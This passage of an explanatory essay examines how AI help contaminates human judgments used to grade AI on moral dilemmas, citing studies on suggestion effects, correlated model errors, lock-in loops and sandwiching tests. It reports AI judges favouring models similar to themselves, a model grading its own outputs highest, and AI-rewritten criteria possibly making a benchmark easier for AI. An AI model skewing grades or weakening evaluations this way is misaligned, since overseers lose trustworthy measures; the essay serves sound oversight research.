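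Telling people that the suggestions came from AI didn't stop the suggestions from swaying them. Without assistance, majorities had chosen 40% of the labels that GPT-4 suggested. With the suggestions, the figure was between 81% and 87% in all three formats, including the one that disclosed their source.

People also agreed with each other more. Only 8% of GPT-4's labels were chosen by all five unassisted people, compared with 38% when the software highlighted those labels in advance. Researchers often treat agreement between raters as a sign of reliability, but here it came partly from showing everyone the same suggestions.

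Labelling themes differs from judging moral dilemmas, and here the AI suggested the answers. A chatbot that only asks questions would probably influence people less. But in both tasks, several answers can be reasonable, and people have no answer key against which to check a plausible suggestion.

In two medical studies, the measured benefit of AI help depended on the standard used to grade people's judgments. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), people marked brief awakenings in sleep recordings. AI help raised their average F1 score from 0.42 to 0.56 when the researchers graded them against the standard used to train the AI, but brought no measurable gain when they were graded against a consensus of human scorers. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) found that an apparent benefit of AI help became small and statistically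 insignificant when a panel of radiologists supplied an independent standard. For value dilemmas, there is no agreed panel of experts to supply one.

### When AI rewrites the marking criteria

Researchers faced the two rival readings when they revised MoReBench, a benchmark of moral reasoning. Under its instructions, each criterion should describe what most good answers would include. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* used GPT-5.4 to check all 11,450 human-written criteria against this rule and propose new wording for those that failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro then reviewed the proposals. This process changed 44% of the criteria, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

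The paper presents this change as a correction. Some human criteria had combined several demands, such as requiring a solution to be both "suitable and humane", so a response could make the main point and still fail. But AI may also have made the test easier for AI, since general criteria are easier to satisfy. After the change, even Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0.

GPT-5.4 doesn't seem to have tailored the criteria to itself. Its score rose by 19.6 points, close to the average rise of 18.4, and Gemma had been within a point of it under the original human criteria too. This doesn't rule out a bias that all the models share. The researchers could test whether the new criteria are better or only easier by having philosophers compare the two versions without knowing which is which.

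### Would another company's model be independent?

Choosing a helper from another company may do little to avoid circularity. In the gap model, if that helper favours the younger patient at a rate of 0.75, the assisted judges' rate would be 0.575. The original AI would then appear to be 0.225 away, which is hardly different from 0.21.

Models from different companies often give the same answers to moral questions. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, gave 500 short moral questions to people and to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2. Pairs of these models agreed 91% of the time, and pairs of people agreed 88% of the time.

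The difference was much larger in the reasons judges gave. When a judge considered an act wrong, they also chose one or more principles it violated, such as avoiding harm or keeping promises. The researchers measured the overlap between two judges by dividing the number of principles both had chosen by the number either had chosen. The overlap averaged 0.69 between models, 0.42 between people, and 0.35 between a person and a model. Panel members who each consulted a different company's model might therefore hear a narrower range of reasons than if they had consulted each other.

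*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) attributes this sort of similarity to overlapping web data, similar designs and training goals, and overlapping methods of fine-tuning.

Similarity also affects grading when AIs act as judges. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often two models make the same mistakes. They started from an existing measure:

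similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two models agree on a question when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 90% of the time, they would agree on 82% of questions by chance. If they instead agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The team's refined version also accounts for which wrong answers the models give and how confident they are.

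Nine AI judges assessed other models' answers to factual and reasoning questions without seeing an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the team adjusted for the models' accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from a more accurate Llama model. Models' mistakes also became more alike as the models became more capable, so this problem may grow.

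These judges were AIs, so the study doesn't show that a person helped by one model would favour models related to it. The measure also needs an answer key, because it uses each model's accuracy to calculate chance agreement, so a developer can't apply it directly to the kidney dilemma.

AI judges from different companies can disagree. *Habermolt* used two AI judges, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, to decide whether group statements represented participants better than a set of baseline statements. For statements written to be specific, GPT rated them better than the baseline 26% of the time and Claude 87%. Switching to another company's model can therefore change a grade a lot, but the disagreement doesn't show which grade to trust.

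### When AI answers for people

Habermolt is a public website where AI representatives deliberate for absent users. A representative interviews its user, keeps notes on their views, and joins discussions at regular intervals. It writes an opinion on the user's behalf, ranks the proposed group statements, and can add another. The Schulze method then picks the winning statement. By the May 2026 report, 159 representatives had written 2,404 opinions.

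A developer who needs thousands of judgments on hard dilemmas could be tempted to use representatives like these to grade AI, because they are always available and appear to speak for real people. They weren't built for that purpose.

AI-assisted judgments may be too similar to one another. The researchers measured how similar the opinions within each discussion were, on a scale where 1 means the same content. Opinions that AI representatives wrote from their notes averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those written after an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 representatives began their opinions with the words "Technical safety governance is". Longer notes didn't make opinions more distinctive. Opinions from representatives that users ran on their own software, presumably with a wider range of models, were just as similar.

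The comparison is imperfect because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who complete an interview may hold more unusual views. Still, the representatives most likely defaulted to the underlying model's usual answers. A developer who counted those 54 opinions as 54 separate judgments would be counting much the same judgment many times.

Users could have corrected their representatives, but only 8 of the 91 people whose representatives the site hosted ever revised an opinion. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but some probably never looked, so the lack of revisions is poor evidence that the opinions were accurate.

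In the gap model, replacing the judges with copies of the AI sets w to 1, so the measured gap is zero however wrong the AI is. *When AI Should Not Decide* (2026), a study of automated job interviews, came close to this situation because the same family of models wrote the candidates' answers and produced most of the reference judgments. The paper acknowledges that agreement with those judgments shows only consistency with a labelling procedure, not that any assessment of a candidate was correct.

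### Judges who have already used AI

Judges who get no AI help on a dilemma may have been discussing similar questions with a chatbot for years. In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, moral shifts from a single session were still measurable two weeks later.

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, argue that AI's influence on how people think undermines the usual ways of keeping data clean. A developer can filter out AI-written text and pay people to write new answers, but if AI has already shaped how those people think, their answers aren't independent of it, however carefully the developer collects them.

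Suppose past AI use has moved people a tenth of the way towards the AI before the developer tests anyone. Unassisted judges who would once have favoured the younger patient at a rate of 0.50 now do so at 0.53. If the developer then adds help with w = 0.3, the measured gap is:

0.9 × 0.7 × 0.30 = 0.189

The developer can measure the effect of the help by comparing assisted and unassisted judges, but can't detect the earlier shift this way because it affected both groups.

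The size of this shift is unknown. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno note that most studies rely on people's stated intentions or self-reported use of AI, and don't observe whether AI decides anything for them. People also ask different questions, use different systems and sometimes distrust the answers, which may keep their views from converging.

### What laboratories do

No known AI lab document from 2025 or 2026 describes giving raters an AI adviser on value dilemmas. The closest case is work by Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind, where AI helped raters check facts rather than judge values. At OpenAI, AI has entered the process less obviously, through the answers people compare and the criteria graders apply.

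*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI study in which about 1,000 people from 19 countries ranked chatbot answers to sensitive questions, including one from a manager who wanted a legal way to avoid hiring women. Each question had four answers, all written by AI to represent different points of view. After ranking them, people rated six pre-generated criteria for a good answer and could write their own. Language models later removed unusable criteria and, with human review, helped condense the rest into a short list for each question. OpenAI had described the same kind of exercise in August 2025.

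Nobody told these people which answer to prefer, so this is a much weaker influence than GPT-4's suggested labels. But they could rank only answers that a model had generated. They could make up for some omissions by adding their own criteria, although the scoring favoured the ready-made ones. In the full version, a criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion written by a participant was rated only by that participant, so a ready-made criterion with the same average rating from 16 people would count twice as much.

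OpenAI also uses AI to grade how well its models follow its published specification. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, report that models such as GPT-5 helped write 596 test prompts with marking instructions, all of which researchers reviewed. GPT-5 Thinking then graded the models' responses. It gave its own the highest score of the models shown, 89%, compared with 87% for the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking.

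*Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) compares this kind of arrangement to a fifth-grader marking their own essays. That is too harsh for OpenAI's test, because people also labelled sample responses and the team checked the marking instructions against those labels. The two-point lead is only about 12 prompts, and it may simply reflect how well GPT-5 Thinking follows the specification. But when the grader and a person disagreed about a sample response, the team considered whether the human label was wrong. That is sensible, since people make mistakes, but it also lets the AI's verdict influence the human standard.

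### Can the errors become permanent?

All these effects could build up if developers train each new AI on judgments that the previous one influenced. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) uses a mathematical model to study when such a loop would trap people in a false belief.

In their model, people and one AI are all trying to estimate some quantity. Each person keeps gathering evidence, which is accurate on average but noisy. In every round, the AI combines what people report and tells them the result, and they combine it with their own evidence. Everyone weighs beliefs by confidence:

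new estimate = (c₁ × estimate₁ + c₂ × estimate₂) / (c₁ + c₂)

new confidence = c₁ + c₂

Suppose a judge estimates from experience that a year of waiting is worth 0.5 of a year of life, while the AI estimates 0.7, and both have a confidence of 4. The judge moves to 0.6 with a confidence of 8. This is reasonable if the AI's figure rests on separate evidence. But if the AI learned it partly from the judge's earlier reports, the judge has counted some evidence twice. The AI then treats the judge's inflated confidence as new evidence and passes it back to the judge.

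Two trust levels slow this process down. The AI multiplies each person's confidence by λ₁, and people multiply the AI's by λ₂. If N is the number of people plus the AI, each trip round the loop multiplies the recycled confidence by:

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If this product is above 1, the recycled confidence grows exponentially, while fresh evidence adds only a fixed amount each round. Early errors soon outweigh everything people learn later, and the group settles permanently on a false value. With 100 people and one AI, N is 101, so trust levels just above 0.1 are enough to push the product above 1. When Qiu and colleagues ran the model with the product at 1.1, all 15 runs ended at a false value. At 0.9, the runs moved towards the true value.

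At a trust level of 0.1, the people in this model give the AI's stated confidence only a tenth of its face value, so they aren't gullible. They go wrong because they never notice that the AI is repeating their own evidence. Real judges who knew that an AI had learned from people like them could allow for that. They might also trust an AI less the more people it had learned from, in which case a large group wouldn't automatically cross the threshold. Qiu and colleagues add that fact-checking, and AI abilities that don't come from human data, could bring a group back towards the truth.

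The model also assumes that there is a true value to find. If reasonable people can differ about how much a year of waiting is worth, "false" has no clear meaning. Even so, the loop could make people much more certain, and their views much more alike, than their own reflection justifies.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the process with language models. They gave 100 GPT-4.1 Nano agents opinions on four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy of the model read all the opinions and announced a summary, and the agents revised their views. On every topic, opinions converged near one extreme or the other. But the agents received no new evidence, and they may conform more readily than people do.

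Qiu and colleagues' real-world evidence comes from 837,989 chats on a website that gave people access to ChatGPT. They measured how varied the moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages were. Over about a year, variety fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among those to GPT-3.5 Turbo. They suggest that increases may come from people learning to use the systems for more purposes.

On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. When the researchers followed heavy users individually, all six measures pointed towards less variety after a switch, but only two were statistically significant. The researchers call this early-stage evidence. It is also evidence about which ideas people brought up, and people can discuss fewer topics while disagreeing about them as much as before.

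Giving everyone a personal AI wouldn't necessarily help. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models assistants that learn their users' values and pull users back towards what they have learned. People rely on an assistant more when it represents their values accurately. This can produce a "trust trap", in which the user and the assistant agree closely while both drift away from the values that would serve them best as society changes. This model, too, assumes that a best set of values exists. If it does, a user in a trust trap would rate the assistant highly even though both had drifted away from those values.

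### Isn't all moral reflection circular?

People have always formed moral views with help. A judge's opinion about kidneys may come partly from parents, a religion, a philosophy course and a conversation with a nurse, and nobody rejects it for that reason. Unassisted judgments also have faults. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation* warns that tests made entirely by hand tend to contain many errors because the experts get no support.

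Reflective equilibrium is also circular in a sense, because people use their principles to correct their judgments about cases and use those judgments to correct their principles. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) recommends a version of this method as a guide for aligning AI. A defender of AI help could say that a judge and an AI who correct each other until they agree are doing what moral reflection has always involved. On this view, their disagreement should shrink, and a developer who insists on the judge's first reaction is preserving an unexamined opinion.

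This is a good defence of letting AI influence judges, but it doesn't justify using the result as a grade. In "wide" reflective equilibrium, people also have to fit their views to background theories from science and philosophy. *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems* (2023) explains that these theories are meant to provide independent support. If one AI supplies the principles, the examples and the background theories, they may fit together perfectly because they share a source.

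Grading also has a different purpose from reflection. A student may learn many true things about ethics from a teacher, but the student's agreement is weak evidence that the teacher is right.

Suppose one of two answers to a dilemma is better, the AI is equally likely to have chosen either, and a judge working alone finds the better one 70% of the time. If the judge agrees with the AI, the chance that the AI is right is 70%. Now suppose the judge simply copies the AI half the time. The judge will agree with the AI 85% of the time when it is right and 65% of the time when it is wrong, so:

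chance that the AI is right, given agreement = 0.85 / (0.85 + 0.65) ≈ 57%

If the judge always copies, the figure is 50%, which is what the developer knew before asking anyone.

An AI could instead give the judge accurate survival figures without revealing its own answer. If the figures raise the judge's accuracy to 90%, then when the judge agrees with the AI, the AI is right 90% of the time. The AI has still influenced the judge, but its influence has made the judge's agreement better evidence. This depends on the figures being accurate. If they were false and the AI had also relied on them to choose its own answer, the judge and the AI would tend to be wrong in the same cases.

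Copying reduces the value of a judge's disagreement less than the value of their agreement. The judge who copies the AI half the time will object to its answer half as often, but when that judge does object, the chance that the AI is wrong is still 70%.

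## How can assisted judgments be tested and kept independent?

A judge who copies the AI and a judge who thinks independently can give the same verdict, so a developer needs a way to tell them apart. The easiest way is to have every judge record a private verdict before getting any help, which shows who changed their verdict and in which direction. Carro and colleagues used this method in their 2026 study to find that debate led people to give up wrong answers more often than right ones. But some judges would have changed their minds anyway after a second look at a hard case.

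A randomly chosen panel working without AI can show how much AI help changes judges' verdicts. If the panel spends as long on the case as the assisted judges do, any difference beyond chance comes from the help. The panel can't show whether that difference is an improvement, and it misses any influence AI had on both groups beforehand. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for such influence on Metaculus, a forecasting website. On 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch, people's forecasts moved towards what AI models later predicted. But people and models were both getting closer to the truth, and once Spiro allowed for this, the remaining shift towards the models' predictions could have been chance (p = 0.36). This is only mildly reassuring, because the study had a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it measured, and the forecasters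 were far more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy the models.

Asking judges to decide a case again without AI a few weeks later reveals verdicts that depended on a vivid phrase or a passing mood. This test does not detect lasting influence, such as the moral shifts that Lyu and colleagues still found after two weeks. Judges may also remember their earlier answer, so the test should include a reworded version of the case.

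### How independent is a second assistant?

Barring the graded model from helping the judges stops it from giving them its own answers, but a related model might still give them the same ones. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used one model's answers as the key for marking other models. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the key, because mistakes they shared with it counted as correct. The inflation was often worst for models from the same company as the key model. Models more accurate than the key lost marks where the key was wrong. Judges who rely on an assistant could similarly excuse mistakes that the graded AI shares with the assistant, and penalise an AI that avoids them.

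Using assistants from several developers catches one company's quirks, but it is much less help against mistakes they share. On 568 forecasting questions, Spiro found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. If all the errors are about the same size and every pair has a correlation of r, then averaging n forecasts is only as good as averaging this many independent ones:

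n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The three models' judgments are equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2, independent judgments. Judgments from three people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1.

Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in multiple-choice tests. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues found that this trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, the kind a developer would use as an assistant.

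Models seem to be no more independent on value questions. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), ten leading US and Chinese models made choices in 3,000 everyday dilemmas. Their totals for ten broad values had a correlation of 0.99 or higher between every pair of models, while people's answers varied widely. Because these are totals, two models could still differ on a particular case. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, compared with a representative sample of Americans, most models gave more weight to care and fairness than to authority, loyalty and sanctity. Each company's larger models were further from the American sample than its smaller ones, so upgrading the assistants could pull every panel further in the same direction.

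Overlapping training data is a likely cause of the models' shared errors, some of which may have come from people. Before ChatGPT existed, human forecasters tended to err in the same subject areas as the models did later (r = 0.87, though Spiro could compare only five areas). A panel that has never used AI could therefore agree with an AI because both share a prejudice that predates AI.

Testers can instruct assistants to lean opposite ways even if they have only one model. This shows whether verdicts follow the assistant, but it doesn't reveal anything that both versions leave out. Swapping the speaking order shows whether verdicts depend on who spoke last, but not whether they depend on who argued better.

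### What happens to dissent on a panel?

Reporting dissent along with the verdict shows which cases are contested, but it misses judges who gave way before the votes were counted. Carro and colleagues studied both panels and single judges, and their results suggest that how a panel reaches its verdict matters.

To form the human panels, the team sorted 216 people's separate answers into 72 groups of three after the experiment. Members of a group had read the same debate but never met. When the team weighted each vote by the judge's stated confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it (p = 0.028). With equal votes, it rose from 43.1% to 62.5%.

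Part of that gain comes from the arithmetic of voting. If each of three independent judges is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability:

p³ + 3p² × (1 − p)

If judges are each right 45% of the time, their majority is right 43% of the time. If each judge improves by 13 points to 58%, the majority improves by 19 points to 62%. But voting makes matters worse when most judges are wrong, and nobody can check whether that is the case on a value dilemma.

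Groups of two to four people discussed the debate for up to ten minutes. Their accuracy did not improve, going from 63.0% to 62.2%, but their average confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1 on a 100-point scale.

The AI panels had three or seven members, and the researchers gave each member a true or false background belief so that every panel started out divided. Voting did not significantly improve the accuracy of panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies, and requiring consensus lowered it from 49.0% to 44.0%. The exception was seven-member panels that mixed different models and personas, where discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, although it had already been 61.3% before the debate.

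The table shows how often members who were in the minority after the debate switched sides during discussion, when nobody required a consensus:

| Panel | Correct minority gave way | Wrong minority gave way |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three mixed members | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven mixed members | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In the uniform panels, correct minorities gave way more often than wrong ones. In the mixed panels they gave way less often, though this reversal was clear only with seven members, not with three (p = 0.21). The mixed panels varied both the models and the personas, so it isn't clear which of these helped. The researchers also created the disagreement themselves. Otherwise, models from different companies might have agreed from the start, leaving no minority.

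Discussion can change an AI panel's values too. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji et al., 2025), six models rated how acceptable it is to harm someone for the greater good, first alone and then in discussion with one or two copies of themselves. The groups were more accepting of direct harm, such as pushing someone to their death, with odds of a higher rating about 1.8 times those for a model alone. Ratings didn't change significantly when the harm was indirect, so the effect might not extend to kidney allocation.

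In earlier research, human groups shifted the same way as the AI groups, apparently because they paid more attention to consequences. The AI groups' reasons varied by model, and some became more willing to break moral rules. A developer who replaced a human panel with AIs could therefore get a different standard just by letting the AIs talk to each other. Keshmirian and colleagues suggest adding dissenting voices but haven't tested this.

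AI panels also match human opinion worst on the questions that divide people. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared the share of people who favoured each verdict with the share of AI answers that did. The best method, a council of several models, was off by 0.22 on average and by about 0.3 when people split evenly. An error of 0.3 would make a 50 to 50 split look like 80 to 20.

### Testing the help where experts know the answer

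Unlike these checks, a substitution test shows whether help leads judges to the right answer, at least for questions that experts can settle. Non-experts answer the questions with AI help, and researchers compare their answers with the experts'.

Ajeya Cotra proposed this design in 2021 and called it "sandwiching" because the AI's ability lies between that of the non-experts and the experts. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) sets out the rules. The non-experts can use the AI however they like but get no input from the experts, who only mark the results at the end. The aim is to find a kind of help reliable enough to use where no expert exists.

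In the first experiment, people answered specialised exam questions, or questions about a long story they had only five minutes to read. The experiment used an answer key in place of experts. With a chatbot's help, people beat the chatbot alone by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36 points. Each task had only five people. Bowman and colleagues also excluded one person from each task whose unaided score (84% and 89%) was so high that they hardly counted as a non-expert.

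*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports less encouraging results from two later studies, in which more structured help gave people no overall advantage over just consulting the model. The model was already very accurate, so there was little room for improvement. Even so, a substitution test can identify help that sounds useful but adds nothing.

A natural way to score such a test is to measure how much of the gap between non-experts and experts the help closes:

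share of gap closed = (assisted − unassisted) / (expert − unassisted)

Suppose 40% of unassisted judges correctly estimate how long a kidney will last, compared with 70% of assisted judges and 90% of transplant doctors. The assistance has closed 60% of the gap between unassisted judges and doctors. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) uses the same basic comparison to measure how close non-experts can get to expert supervision of an AI that develops software.

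### What could replace the expert on a value question?

Developers can't assume that a panel of ethicists will give the right verdicts to test assisted judgments against, because the evidence that ethicists judge better is weak. In *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025), 586 members of the public compared answers that moral philosophers, lay people and six AI models gave to 12 new scenarios. The raters considered how well each answer identified what mattered morally, weighed it, gave reasons, reached a clear conclusion and noticed missing information. The philosophers did no better than the lay people on any of these. This doesn't prove that philosophers lack expertise, because lay raters may not recognise a better analysis. The study also used only the best answer from each group for each scenario, which could hide a difference between typical members.

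Long deliberation without AI is closer to reflective equilibrium, and gives people time to find their own mistakes. But discussion itself also affects people's judgments. In some studies, human groups became more willing to sacrifice one person for many. Keshmirian and colleagues cite another in which groups that had to divide limited resources moved towards helping the worst-off. The direction of the shift may depend on how the organisers frame the question. Carro's groups became more confident without becoming more accurate, though they talked for only a few minutes.

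Researchers could instead check whether judges agree on the factual premises, and compare those premises with the records. This is the most reliable substitute, but it doesn't test how judges weigh values.

Finally, researchers can score the reasoning and ignore the verdict, as *MoReBench* does, but somebody has to decide what good reasoning includes. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* compared experts' marking criteria with criteria that AI models wrote for the same dilemmas. In a sample of 100 cases, considerations that only the AI lists included outnumbered those that only the experts' lists included by more than two to one. Some of the AI additions may be trivial, and listing considerations seems easier than using them in an analysis. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, wrote lists that captured 81% of what the experts' criteria covered, but its analyses scored only 54%.

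Test cases should look more like real case files, which mix relevant facts with irrelevant ones. Kilov and colleagues found that AI models did at least as well as lay people on tidy dilemmas from published datasets, but when irrelevant facts were mixed in, three of the six models were worse than lay people at identifying the relevant ones.

### A full test on one kidney

A developer could combine these checks to decide between the 64-year-old who has waited six years and the 30-year-old who has waited one. The developer would first write down which results will count as improvement, capture or undecided.

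1. Each of 400 judges reads the case file alone and privately chooses a patient. They also state their confidence, estimate how many years the kidney would add to each patient's life, and say how many years of life a year of waiting is worth.
2. The developer randomly divides the judges into four groups of 100. One group spends more time thinking alone. Another reads a fact sheet that an AI has drafted from transplant records and statisticians have checked. The other two read the same sheet and then talk to an assistant, which argues for the younger patient in one group and the older in the other. Two models from other companies play each part equally often.
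3. All the judges give a second private verdict and their reasons.
4. The judges who had an assistant now talk to one that argues for the other patient, and then give another verdict. This shows whether the order matters.
5. Everyone judges a changed case in which the younger patient has a rare tissue type and may never get another offer.
6. Two weeks later, the judges decide the original case and a reworded one without AI.

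The table shows four possible results, all invented, as the percentage of judges who choose the older patient in step 3:

| Result | Alone | Fact sheet | Assistant for younger | Assistant for older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement | 40 | 62 | 60 | 65 |
| Capture | 40 | 43 | 22 | 66 |
| Undecided (shared push) | 40 | 43 | 70 | 73 |
| Undecided (stable split) | 48 | 51 | 47 | 53 |

In the first row, the fact sheet changed the judges' verdicts and the assistants' advocacy made little difference. To count this as improvement, the developer should find that judges' survival estimates moved towards the statisticians' figures, that most judges who switched had changed their estimates, and that the new verdicts lasted two weeks. Judges who switched because the younger patient would get other offers should also hesitate over the changed case in step 5. These results would show that the judges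 were better informed, but not that 62% is the right level of support for the older patient.

In the second row, the verdict depends on which assistant a judge happened to get, so the developer should discard the assisted verdicts, even if the judges are still sure of them two weeks later.

The third row is harder to interpret. Both assistants moved people towards the older patient, including the one that argued against that choice. They may have raised a good point that the fact sheet lacked, or shared a bias. The case is undecided until the developer reads the conversations, finds the point and puts it to new judges without the assistants.

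In the fourth row, judges remain evenly divided whatever help they get. The developer can still grade an AI's facts and reasoning on this case, but shouldn't mark it wrong for choosing either patient. A case also counts as undecided if the verdict changes with the order of the assistants in step 4.

The final report gives how each group split before and after help, the dissenters' reasons, the judges' confidence, and the models and instructions used for each assistant. In the case of improvement, 38% of the judges with the fact sheet still chose the younger patient. A grader could mark down an AI that ignores future offers or treats the older patient's wait as irrelevant, but not one that chooses the younger patient for a reason those judges gave.

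Even with 400 judges, 100 in each group, two groups have to differ by about 14 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The five-point gap between the assistants in the first row is therefore consistent with no influence or a sizeable one. Detecting a difference of five points would take nearly 800 judges per group, and often more.

The cost adds up quickly. Carro and colleagues paid participants an average of about £10 to £20 an hour, depending on the experiment. At £17 an hour, 400 judges who each spend 80 minutes on the two sessions would cost about £9,000. Running the test on all 500 of MoReBench's public dilemmas would cost about £4.5 million, before paying the statisticians or replacing unusable answers. (Carro's team recruited about 690 people and kept 507 responses.)

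A developer could instead run the full test on a random sample of dilemmas and use less intensive checks on the rest. *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024) similarly suggests having experts check only a portion of ethics tests that AI has labelled. The sample should include plenty of the hardest dilemmas, since help that works on easy ones may still mislead judges where they are least sure.
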